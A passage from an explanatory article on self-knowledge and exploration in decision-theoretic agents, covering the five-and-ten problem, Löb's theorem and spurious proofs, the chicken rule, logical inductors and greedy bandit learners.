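# Exploration and self-knowledge in decision-theoretic agents

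## What it means for an agent to predict its own actions

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among its possible actions. The agent has preferences over outcomes, which theorists usually represent as a number called utility, and expectations about the outcome of each action. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Following this advice requires many predictions. Some may be about the agent's own behaviour, and these cause problems. Researchers in logic, computer science and philosophy have studied these problems and a common remedy called exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action regardless of the outcome it expects.

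In the usual example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It should take the $10. But suppose it is certain that it will take the $5, because it has studied its own program or has watched itself make this choice many times. To find out whether that would be a mistake, it has to work out what it would get by taking the $10, but none of its knowledge is about a world in which, as far as it knows, it does that. The self-knowledge problem is that an agent confident of what it will do has no well-founded expectation of what would happen if it did something else.

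An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill can read the number on each, but if it predicts that it will take the $5, it still has to estimate what would happen if an agent that takes $5 took $10 instead. One possible answer is that something must have gone badly wrong with it. The agent has no evidence for its estimate, so the estimate could be any amount. If it is below $5, the agent takes the $5, its prediction about itself comes true, and it never finds out what it would have gained by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this example, usually called the five-and-ten problem, in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that agents face when they are part of the world they reason about.

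LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a version of the problem that needs no mathematics. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it will take the $5. It knows that it always takes the larger amount, so it infers that the $5 must be worth more than the alternative, and it takes the $5. Its mistake is to treat its choice as evidence that the choice is right. Whether an algorithm can make this mistake depends on how much it can deduce about itself.

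### Inside and outside the environment

Classical models avoid the problem by placing the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant describe Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function, because each sequence of button presses determines what appears on the screen. Alexei is not in the game, so he cannot learn from it which button he will press next, and his action is a free input. The best-known formal agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which assigns probabilities to all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

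The second character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she models, smaller than that world and made of the same pieces. Her action is a fact about the one environment that contains her, rather than an input to a function she can evaluate. Only one of her possible actions ever happens, so it is no longer clear what she means when she calls that action better than the others.

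*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes environment models, which take actions as inputs and predict observations, from joint models, which take no inputs and predict actions and observations together as one stream. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) use joint prediction. They benefit from holding beliefs about themselves and the world in one model, because their own actions then become evidence about the world, including other agents in it. The five-and-ten problem is a drawback of the same coupling.

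### Dividing by the probability of an action

An agent with a joint model still has to get from it a value for each action, and the obvious tool is conditional expectation. Write A for the action the agent takes, U for the utility it receives and P for its probabilities. The expected utility conditional on an action a is the average utility over just those possibilities in which the agent takes a:

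E[U | A = a] = Σ u × P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)

The sum runs over the possible utilities u, and dividing by P(A = a) rescales the weights so that they add up to one. If the agent is certain that it will not take a, then P(A = a) and every joint probability in the sum are 0. The formula becomes 0/0, which leaves the action's value undefined rather than zero.

A conditional probability whose denominator is 0 can be defined by convention. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets it to 1 to simplify the proofs. An agent that used this convention would give probability 1 to getting $10 and also probability 1 to getting nothing, both conditional on an action it had ruled out. The convention avoids dividing by 0 but gives the agent no new information about what would happen if it took the action.

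A real agent can't rule out hardware failure, so P(A = a) is tiny rather than zero and the ratio exists. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains why this does not help much. An agent might be almost certain to choose the worse of two actions, and choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on choosing the better action, its circuits are damaged and it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The better action therefore looks bad to the agent, even though taking it would not cause the damage.

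To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the agent gives probability 0.001 to a malfunction in which it grabs the $10 bill and ends up with nothing. Without a malfunction, taking the $10 always yields $10. In the first five rows of the table, the probability of the malfunction stays at 0.001 while the agent becomes more certain that it will not take the $10 on purpose. The last row removes the malfunction too.

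| Takes $10 on purpose, gets $10 | Takes $10 by malfunction, gets $0 | P(A = $10) | E[U given A = $10] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.500 | $9.98 |
| 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.010 | $9.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | $5.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | $0.91 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | $0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The bills are the same in every row, and the $5 bill is always worth $5, so the comparison flips when the agent thinks it is less likely to take the $10 on purpose than by accident. After that the reasoning reinforces itself, because the low expectation is now the agent's reason for not taking the $10 on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar agent that always takes the left path because it thinks only a damaged version of itself would go right. They say the agent has gone wrong if that thought is its only reason for going left.

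A tiny denominator also magnifies ordinary errors. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that has not yet worked out how "and" works for two particular sentences, and so gives probability 0.12 to both being true but only 0.01 to one of the sentences. The conditional probability is then 1,200 per cent. The numerator is too high by at least 0.11, an error that would change the ratio by only 0.22 if the denominator were 0.5.

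### Evidential and causal decision theory

An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, E[U | A = a]. It treats each action as evidence about the world and estimates how good the world is given that evidence. Everything in the table above is therefore a problem for the theory.

Under causal decision theory, the agent instead judges an action by what it would cause. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent represents its beliefs as a graph of causes and effects, cuts the arrows that lead into its own action, sets that action to the one it is considering and infers the effects. In the malfunction example, this cuts the link from faulty circuits to grabbing the bill, so the agent values taking the $10 at $9.99, however unlikely it is to do so.

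Causal decision theory never divides by P(A = a), but it requires someone to supply a causal graph. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of an embedded agent contains many transistors or neurons but no single node for "the action", and that causal decision theory does not specify how to draw one. A learning agent has the further difficulty of finding out the effects of an action it never takes.

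*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* also argues that the two kinds of expectation should agree. It claims that any agent whose expectations about what would happen if it took an action differ from its conditional expectations is open to a Dutch book (a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss). If so, getting the conditional expectations right matters whichever theory one prefers. But the argument seems weakest where the self-knowledge problem is worst, because bets about the result of an action are settled only if the agent sometimes takes it.

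### How a program can be unsure of its own output

A computer program can assign probabilities to its own actions even if it is deterministic. This may seem odd, because the output of a deterministic program follows from its code and input, so a program with access to its own code seems to have everything it needs to be certain of what it will do.

An agent trying to predict its own actions lacks the time to work them out. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known algorithm. Someone who knows the algorithm may be unsure of the output because they did not see the input, which may have come from a coin toss. This uncertainty is empirical, and removing it takes an observation. They may also be unsure because they have not yet reasoned out what the program does, which might be to report whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.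 This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and thinking for longer can remove it.

A program in the middle of a decision is logically uncertain about its own output because it hasn't finished computing it. It can still guess what the output will be. In *What Would I Do?*, a talk on algorithms that predict themselves, Garrabrant points out that the output of a deterministic algorithm is a logical sentence. An algorithm with a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences can therefore look up the probability of its own output and use it in computing that output.

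Ordinary probability theory does not provide the method. It requires that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Any true claim about a digit of π follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeyed this rule would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same rule, it would already be sure of its own next action.

### Logical inductors

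Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for good probabilities under logical uncertainty, and they call a reasoner that meets it a logical inductor. The idea comes from the stock market: every sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. On each day n, the inductor posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, which is the probability it assigns to that sentence. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process, something like a community of mathematicians adding checked proofs to a database, reveals more and more theorems.

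A trader is a strategy for betting against the market's prices. On each day n, it takes in n and the history of prices and issues orders to buy and sell. Suppose the inductor priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would be out of pocket until the proof appeared, and from then on would gain 50 cents a day without limit. Such a trader exploits the market, meaning that its net worth, on any assessment that fits the theorems proved so far, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it, where "efficient" means that the time needed to compute the orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

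Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such markets exist by constructing one. Each day their algorithm pools a larger collection of traders and finds prices at which the pool as a whole has almost nothing to gain by trading. A trader with more money can place larger bets and move a price further towards its own estimate, so traders lose influence as they lose money.

Sentences can be about the prices themselves, such as a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it at 40 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 60 cents, when it is false. If their orders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which trading stopped. The definition therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, which guarantees a price in between at which a trader neither buys nor sells. The same loop arises when an agent consults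 a prediction of its own action and then does the opposite, so the requirement matters for such agents too.

An inductor that meets the criterion predicts well in the long run on sequences of sentences that are easy to write down. If every sentence in such a sequence is provable, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if its proof is found much later. If the truth values look random to any efficient method, the price approaches the frequency with which the sentences are true, such as 10 per cent for claims that a remote digit of π is a 7. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts inductors, whose confidence can change while proofs are still being found, with agents that rely on proof search, for which a statement is either proved within the time allowed or not.

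The guarantees don't apply to any particular day. The market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to 0 on day 23. Convergence can be extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. The algorithm also makes no decisions, so someone has to write an agent that reads the prices and acts on them.

Suppose such an agent faces the $5 and $10 bills once a day, and write A_n for its choice on day n. The sentences "A_n = 5" are easy to write down, and each true one becomes provable once the agent's program has run. If the agent takes the $5 every day, the price of "A_n = 5" approaches 1 and the price of "A_n = 10" approaches 0, because otherwise a trader could make unlimited profit by betting on the agent's choices. The denominator of E[U | A_n = 10] therefore shrinks as the inductor gets better at predicting the agent.

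Traders can also bet on the numerator. Suppose the price of "A_n = 10" is 10 cents and the price of "A_n = 10 and the agent gets $10" is 2 cents, which makes the conditional probability of getting the money 0.2. A trader whose own estimate is higher can buy one share of the longer sentence for 2 cents and sell a fifth of a share of the shorter one, also for 2 cents, so the position costs nothing. If the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, the trader collects $1 and owes 20 cents. If the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing, the trader owes 20 cents. If the agent takes the $5, no money changes hands. Together, the two trades make a conditional bet, which is a bet on the result of an action that is fully refunded if the action does not happen. A trader with a false opinion about the $10 therefore loses money only on days when the agent takes the $10.

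## The five-and-ten problem in agents that reason by proof

The early work on the five-and-ten problem was about agents that use no probabilities. Such an agent reads its own code and the code of its environment, and looks for proofs of what follows from each action. Even if its axioms are true, so that everything it proves is also true, it can still take the $5.

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, described the basic design in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). The world is a deterministic program that runs the agent as one of its parts and returns the agent's utility. The agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if I take action a, I get utility u". It then takes the action with the best result it has proved. *Embedded Agency* has a simple version for the two bills, which looks like this in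 pseudocode:

```
U():
    return A()

A():
    search all proofs up to length N for a proof of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x greater than y
    if there is one, return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

U is the world, which pays the agent the amount it chooses. A is the agent, which can refer to its own code through quining, a technique that lets a program reconstruct its own text. The agent takes the $5 if it can prove that taking the $5 has the better result, and otherwise it takes the $10.

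The search could succeed even though the $5 is worth less than the $10, because the arrow is weaker than an ordinary "if". "P → Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. If the agent does not take the $10, then "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000" are both true.

### Löb's theorem

The agent needs a set of axioms to prove things from, and the usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express facts about what a program returns and about what PA itself can prove. Write □φ for the sentence "φ has a proof in PA", and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that it does have one. Löb's theorem is then:

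If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

In words, if PA can prove that φ is true if it is provable in PA, then PA can prove φ. Anyone who trusts PA believes □φ → φ for every sentence φ, since this means that whatever PA proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can also prove φ. If φ is a contradiction, □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

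Löb's theorem can also help agents, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's, and mutual defection looks as stable as mutual cooperation. But a proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy would cause it to cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

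### How the agent proves itself into taking the $5

The same mechanism is harmful in the five-and-ten problem. Let S be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose that S has a proof and that the agent's search is long enough to reach it.
2. S has the form the agent is looking for, with x = 5 and y = 0. The search therefore succeeds, and A() = 5.
3. The world returns whatever the agent returns, so U() = 5. The first half of S is true.
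4. Since A() = 5, the sentence "A() = 10" is false. A false sentence implies anything, so the second half of S is true.
5. S is therefore true if it has a proof. Steps 2 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out, and PA ⊢ □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ S.
7. The agent finds a proof of this kind and takes the $5.

PA can also prove "A() = 10 → U() = 10" directly from the world's code. This does not contradict S. Together, the two sentences imply that the agent does not take the $10, which is true. So the agent has made no logical error that it could find by checking its work, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that more thinking or learning will not correct the problem. Some doubt about the situation does not necessarily help either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can go through the same argument for the case in which it does.

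The derivation requires a long enough search. In step 5, □S means that S has a proof, however long, but the agent in step 2 only finds proofs up to length N. Barasz and colleagues note that there are versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that these give the corresponding results when N is large enough. A very short search would find nothing, and the agent would take the $10 by default.

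The agent's design is also lopsided, as Demski and Garrabrant admit. It acts only on proofs that favour the $5, so it doesn't matter which of these proofs it finds first. The order of the search would matter for a fairer agent, which would look for any proof of what the two actions lead to and then take the better action.

### Search order and proof length

If the fairer agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because proving that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10 requires only a few steps. But this depends on the world being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev considers a world that performs a long and complicated computation before paying out the larger amount. Any non-spurious proof about the larger amount has to follow that computation, while a spurious proof stays about as short as before because it only has to show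 that the agent never reaches the computation. An agent that starts with the actions whose proofs are likely to be short could then find the spurious proof first.

Slepnev's post also describes a specific agent that fails, which makes precise a worry raised by Benja Fallenstein. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. The search program looks only for a proof that taking the worse action gives 5 and not taking it gives at most 5. If the program finds such a proof, the agent takes the worse action, which makes the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the program finds it. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to this work, comments that the search program differs from an ordinary one only in that it ignores natural proofs. The agent can therefore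 check that every proof is valid and still be led to the worse action by the choice of proofs it receives.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows how the order in which an agent checks possible utilities determines its choice. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given sentence has a proof in PA. For each action a, the agent goes through a list of possible utilities and records the first u for which "A() = a → U() = u" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The derivation of the failure must infer from "there is a proof that the $10 gives 0" that the agent records 0 for the $10. This inference works only if PA can prove that the agent checks 0 before the other values. If it always worked, the agent could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and PA would contradict itself.

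Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent records either an action's true utility or the first value on its list for that action. His result implies the following for the two bills when ties go to the $10 bill.

| First value checked for the $5 | First value checked for the $10 | Recorded for the $5 | Recorded for the $10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | $10 |
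| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent makes the right choice for a bad reason. It proves that it will not take the $5, and so records its value as zero. Whether a spurious proof hurts or helps the agent depends on a detail of its programming unrelated to the payoffs.

All these agents compare an action they take with one they don't. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* shows that this comparison makes them vulnerable. An agent that settles for any action with a proved utility of at least 7 needs a proof only about the action it takes, and if the proved statement is true, the agent does get at least 7. It takes the $10. But an agent with a fallback option, which it abandons only for something provably better, is still vulnerable. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that taking it would give a utility of 1 and take the $5 instead,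 which makes the proof's conclusion vacuously true.

### What the informal version leaves out

In the informal version of the problem, the agent treats its own choice of the $5 as evidence that the $5 is worth more. This argument rests on different premises from the proof, but it is easy to mistake for a summary of it because both are circular and both end with the agent taking the $5.

The informal agent has to know that it always chooses well. A proof-based agent would have trouble proving this about itself, because it would first have to prove that its own proofs never lead to false conclusions, and Löb's theorem limits how far PA can prove its own soundness. The derivation of S doesn't need this knowledge, because it uses only the line of code that makes the agent return 5 when its search succeeds.

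The informal argument also has no good way to get from a supposition to an action. If an agent supposes it will take the $5 and finds that this would make $5 worth more than $10, it should reject the supposition as absurd and conclude that it will not take the $5. The formal argument supposes that a proof exists, and Löb's theorem then removes the supposition, leaving a proof that the agent can find and act on. The informal agent ends up with a false belief about the bills, while the formal agent proves only true sentences but mistakenly treats "A() = 10 → U() = 0" as a reason to avoid the $10.

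### The chicken rule

One repair is to make sure that the agent can never prove that it will not take an action. Nesov proposed the chicken rule for this purpose in 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Later that year, Slepnev used the rule in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its decision algorithm had a certain output, and chooses the output with the best consequences. With PA as the proof system, the agent is:

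```
A():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() ≠ a", return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u
```

Suppose PA proved the bad sentence "A() = 10 → U() = 0". It also proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the world's code. The agent cannot receive both 0 and 10, so PA would prove "A() ≠ 10". The first loop would then make the agent take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. If PA also proved "A() ≠ 5", the agent would take whichever bill it checked first, and PA would still have proved something false. So if PA proves only true sentences, it does not prove the bad sentence. The only utility the agent can find for the $10 is then 10, the only one it can find for the $5 is 5, and it takes the $10.

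If the agent's proof search is bounded, the argument only has to assume that PA is consistent. Such an agent always halts, and PA can trace any halting computation and prove its result. If the agent found a proof of "A() ≠ 10" and therefore took the $10, PA would also prove "A() = 10", which is a contradiction. The first loop must search slightly longer proofs than the second, because the proof of "A() ≠ 10" joins two proofs about utilities.

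Slepnev's agent has no limit and relies on an oracle whose answers PA cannot always verify. His argument therefore assumes that PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true sentences. He originally wrote that a bad proof would make the system "inconsistent", but changed this to "unsound" after a reader corrected him.

So under these assumptions the rule never fires. Someone who trusts PA can see this, but the agent with the oracle cannot prove it. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that PA does not prove "A() ≠ 10" would also prove that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. The rule's protection depends on PA being unable to prove that the rule never fires. If PA could prove this, and that the agent finds only the correct utilities, it could also prove from the rest of the program that the agent takes the $10. PA would then prove "A() ≠ 5", and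 the rule would make the agent take the $5. When the search has a limit, PA can prove what the agent will do, but only with proofs too long for the agent to find.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't find the rule wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He is also unsure whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't help when PA cannot prove an action's utility. Slepnev's agent gives up if it finds no provable utility for some action, and he says this often happens in games where the players are not in symmetrical positions.

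### Agents without an explicit chicken rule

A commenter on *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post about the learning version of the problem, claims that agents with a halting oracle, or agents defined in modal logic, do not need the chicken rule. Slepnev did use the rule in an agent with a halting oracle, but the commenter refers to an older post, Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), whose comments date back to 2014. In those comments, Slepnev remarks that the rule has disappeared from the new formulation and that he can't remember why it was necessary. Fallenstein replies that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action. An agent that considers every provable utility and acts on the highest plays chicken implicitly.

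Slepnev's first agent, from 2010, already worked this way. It collected all the proofs it could find and took the action with the largest utility it had proved. Suppose it had found a proof that it would not take the $10. It could then easily prove "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000", since a false sentence implies anything. The agent would then prefer the $10 to the $5 and take it, contradicting the first proof. So it finds no such proof if PA is consistent and the limit allows the extra step.

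LessWrong's entry on the five-and-ten problem describes similar reasoning as a failure, sometimes called the heavy ghost problem. An agent reasons that it will never take the $5, so taking the $5 implies any utility at all, so it should take the $5. A consistent agent of the 2010 type cannot prove the first step, because if it proved that it would never take the $5, it would take the $5. An agent that merely assumed it would choose well could make this mistake.

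The implicit rule is easiest to see in an algorithm from Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o", return a
return the first action on the list
```

If PA proved that the agent would not take some action a, it would also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent would then take either a or another action that PA has proved to lead to the best outcome. If PA is sound, the agent can't take a, so it takes the other action and does get the best outcome. If PA doesn't prove of any action that the agent won't take it, then no proof about an action's outcome depends on the action not being taken. Either way, the agent gets the best outcome that it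 can prove to be attainable. Benson-Tilsen also shows that, for his agents, no other search order is safe in every problem. Each list has to start with the highest possible utility, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any utility. The explicit clause is therefore optional, but the agent still has to rank an action at the top if it finds a proof that it will not take that action.

The guarantee holds only when the algorithm is analysing itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider asking it what would be best for a different program, one that always returns "Low" even though "Medium" and "High" are available and lead to better outcomes. PA can prove that this program does not return "Medium", and so can prove that if it does return "Medium", the best outcome follows. If the algorithm checks "Medium" before "High", it recommends "Medium". The algorithm would expose the mistake if it acted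 on its own recommendation, but here the other program acts.

Modal versions replace the search program with formulas of provability logic, in which □ is an operator that means "PA proves". Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if its action depends only on which statements about its opponent's behaviour are provable, and FairBot is one example. Slepnev applies the same logic to single decisions. In his simplest case, A stands for "the agent acts", O stands for "the good outcome happens", and the agent is the formula

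A ↔ □(A → O).

The agent acts exactly when PA proves A → O, meaning that acting (A) leads to the good outcome (O). If the good outcome happens just when the agent acts, A → O is trivially provable, and the agent acts. If the good outcome happens just when the agent does not act, A → O is equivalent to "the agent does not act". A proof of that would make the agent act, and PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, there is no such proof, and the agent does not act and gets the good outcome.

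For larger problems, Slepnev's agent considers every provable sentence that links its actions to an outcome, and picks the actions whose outcome it ranks highest. Slepnev at first said that spurious sentences were unprovable in this setting. Fallenstein corrected him in the comments, explaining that the agent either finds no spurious sentences or gets the best possible outcome anyway, as in the last row of the table above.

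None of this carries over directly to an agent that uses probabilities. Abram Demski notes in the same comments that the chicken rule is still useful to an agent that conditions on its own actions, because it prevents division by zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that even a rule of taking any action that has probability 0 might only raise that probability to an infinitesimal, smaller than any positive real number. According to a reply under *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a more practical difficulty is that in many problems the agent lacks the computing power to prove what any of its actions would lead to, and has to generalise from what happened before.

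## Why a learning agent can misjudge an action it never takes

An agent that learns from experience can misjudge the value of taking the $10 without proving anything. A logical inductor learns from the bets its traders win or lose, and bets about an action the agent never takes are never settled. In the 2017 post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant uses this gap to construct a counterexample in which an agent chooses by consulting a genuine logical inductor and settles on the $5.

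### A rich trader and a bet that never pays out

On day n the agent, A_n, outputs either 5 or 10. Its utility U_n is A_n/10, so taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. The inductor supplies an expected utility conditional on each action, and the agent follows this rule:

A_n = 5 if E_n[U_n | A_n = 5] > E_n[U_n | A_n = 10], and A_n = 10 otherwise.

Garrabrant describes an inductor for which the agent converges to taking 5, even though taking 10 is better. He starts from a construction like the one in *Logical Induction*, but gives a single trader most of the money. Every day this trader spends all its wealth on conditional bets that hold the expected utility of taking 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking 10 at about 0.

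This example uses invented amounts and a simplified market. A rich trader has $990 and bets that taking 10 would yield 0. The other traders have $10 between them and correctly think it would yield 1. The two sides trade a contract that pays U_n dollars if the agent takes 10 and refunds the buyer if the agent takes 5. At a price of 1 cent, the other traders can afford 1,000 contracts. The rich trader could lose 99 cents on each, so its $990 covers exactly 1,000. The market therefore settles at 1 cent, which gives the agent an expected utility of 0.01 for taking 10. All the traders agree about taking 5, so contracts on it cost 50 cents and pay 50 cents.

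| Day | Rich trader's money at the start | E[U given 5] | E[U given 10] | Agent takes | Contracts about 5 | Contracts about 10 | Rich trader's money at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | no gain or loss | void | $990 |
| 2 | $990 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | no gain or loss | void | $990 |
| 3 | $990 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 5 | no gain or loss | void | $990 |
| 4, if the agent took 10 | $990 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 10 | void | loss of $990 | $0 |

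If the agent took 10 just once, the rich trader would owe $1,000 on contracts it had sold for $10, and the other traders would end up with all the money. The next day's price would be $1, and the agent would take 10 from then on. But the prices on day 4 are the same as on day 3, so the agent takes 5 again and the outcome in the last row never occurs.

Garrabrant assumes that the market learns A_n and U_n in time for day n + 1, so that the trader has its money back before it bets again. If the results arrive later, the trader can use the same strategy on days spaced further apart.

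The other traders are right about the 10 but cannot profit from it, because their bets are void. To move the price, they would need more money relative to the rich trader. They might make money elsewhere, for example by predicting digits of π. But the pool of traders as a whole gains almost nothing, so a trader's winnings come mostly from other traders' losses, and the rich trader never loses. Traders who join the pool later start with too little money to matter. The definition of a logical inductor also allows the false price, because it only rules out unlimited profit at limited risk.

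A commenter on the post, William_S, suggested adding traders with enough money to keep the market's probability for every action above some minimum. Another commenter, Sam Eisenstat, replied that this would not cost the rich trader anything, because that trader loses money only if the agent takes 10, and raising the market's probability of that action does not make the agent take it.

William_S also asked whether a trader with most of the wealth was representative of the difficulty. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often must consider the worst case, such as a hostile trader with enough money. The counterexample therefore shows that a logical inductor can mislead an agent in this way, but not how often this would happen.

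A spurious counterfactual is an agent's false belief about what would happen if it took an action, which persists because the agent does not take that action. Garrabrant regards the spurious proofs in the previous section as another form of the same problem.

### When the agent can prove what the 10 is worth

The agent's utility is a tenth of the amount it takes, so "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a very short proof. Eisenstat points out that an inductor could use this fact to get the example right if it gave probability 1 to everything already proved and its prices were propositionally consistent, meaning that they respected the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The price of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" would then equal the price of "A_n = 10". As long as these prices were above 0, their ratio would be 1, and the rich trader could not change it. An ordinary inductor's prices need not be this consistent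 on any given day, and dividing by the tiny price of "A_n = 10" magnifies any mismatch.

Eisenstat doesn't think his repair solves the general problem, because the example represents decisions whose results the agent cannot prove in time. If the agent needed a week to calculate what the 10 is worth but had to choose today, it would have no proved fact to constrain the price, and the rich trader could hold it at 1 cent as before. The repair works for the two bills because the agent can calculate their value without learning it.

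### Greedy learners

The rich trader's bets are void whether or not the agent can predict its own choice, so the same problem affects simpler learners that have no model of themselves. The standard example is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. A greedy learner always chooses the arm that looks best from the results so far.

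Suppose every arm pays either $1 or nothing, and a greedy learner has pulled each arm once. If the best arm paid nothing and another arm paid $1, the learner will never pull the best arm again, because the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other arm's average can fall but never reaches 0. For two arms that pay with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of this start is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example with matching odds, in which the greedy learner misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01 and loses nothing after the first pulls with probability 0.81. The learner's regret is the reward it gives up by not always pulling the best arm. Since an unlucky learner keeps losing reward forever, expected regret grows in proportion to time.

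Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact condition for this failure. Their learner has a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true, and each hypothesis assigns an average reward to every arm. In each round the learner finds the hypothesis that best fits its data and pulls the arm that this hypothesis ranks highest. A decoy is a false hypothesis that recommends an inferior arm but is right about what that arm pays. If f* is the true hypothesis, a* is the best arm and d is the arm that the decoy recommends, then:

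f_decoy(d) = f*(d) < f*(a*)

If the list contains a decoy and the learner starts with one result from each arm, it has a positive probability of pulling d in every later round. Without a decoy, the learner's expected regret grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts with.

For the two bills, the true hypothesis is that the 5 yields 0.5 and the 10 yields 1. The hypothesis that the 5 yields 0.5 and the 10 yields 0 is a decoy, because it makes the 5 the better choice and gives the correct value for it. The learner can therefore take the 5 any number of times without getting evidence against the decoy. But if the learner knows that the two averages add up to 1.5, it can work out the value of the 10 from the value of the 5 and rule out the decoy. Slivkins and colleagues mention two arms with a known sum as a case in which the greedy learner succeeds. Eisenstat's repair also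 relies on knowing a fact that fixes the value of the 10 without the agent having to take it.

The proof that a decoy can trap the learner relies on two unlikely events. The initial rewards from the other arms must happen to resemble the decoy's predictions, and the average reward from the decoy's arm must then stay close to its true value forever. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of both can be very small. But decoys are common, so the greedy learner can get stuck in almost every instance of several standard bandit problems, including those in which the average reward is a linear function of an arm's features. The learner does better when there are very many arms, which *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* attributes to "free" exploration.

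### A prior that threatens disaster

A greedy learner gets stuck only when its observations happen to mislead it. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that AIXI, the idealised agent that considers all computable environments, can get stuck without any misleading observation. AIXI starts with a prior, the weight it gives each environment before seeing any data. Every environment must have some weight, but the agent's designer can otherwise choose the weights freely. Leike and Hutter use this freedom to construct what they call a dogmatic prior.

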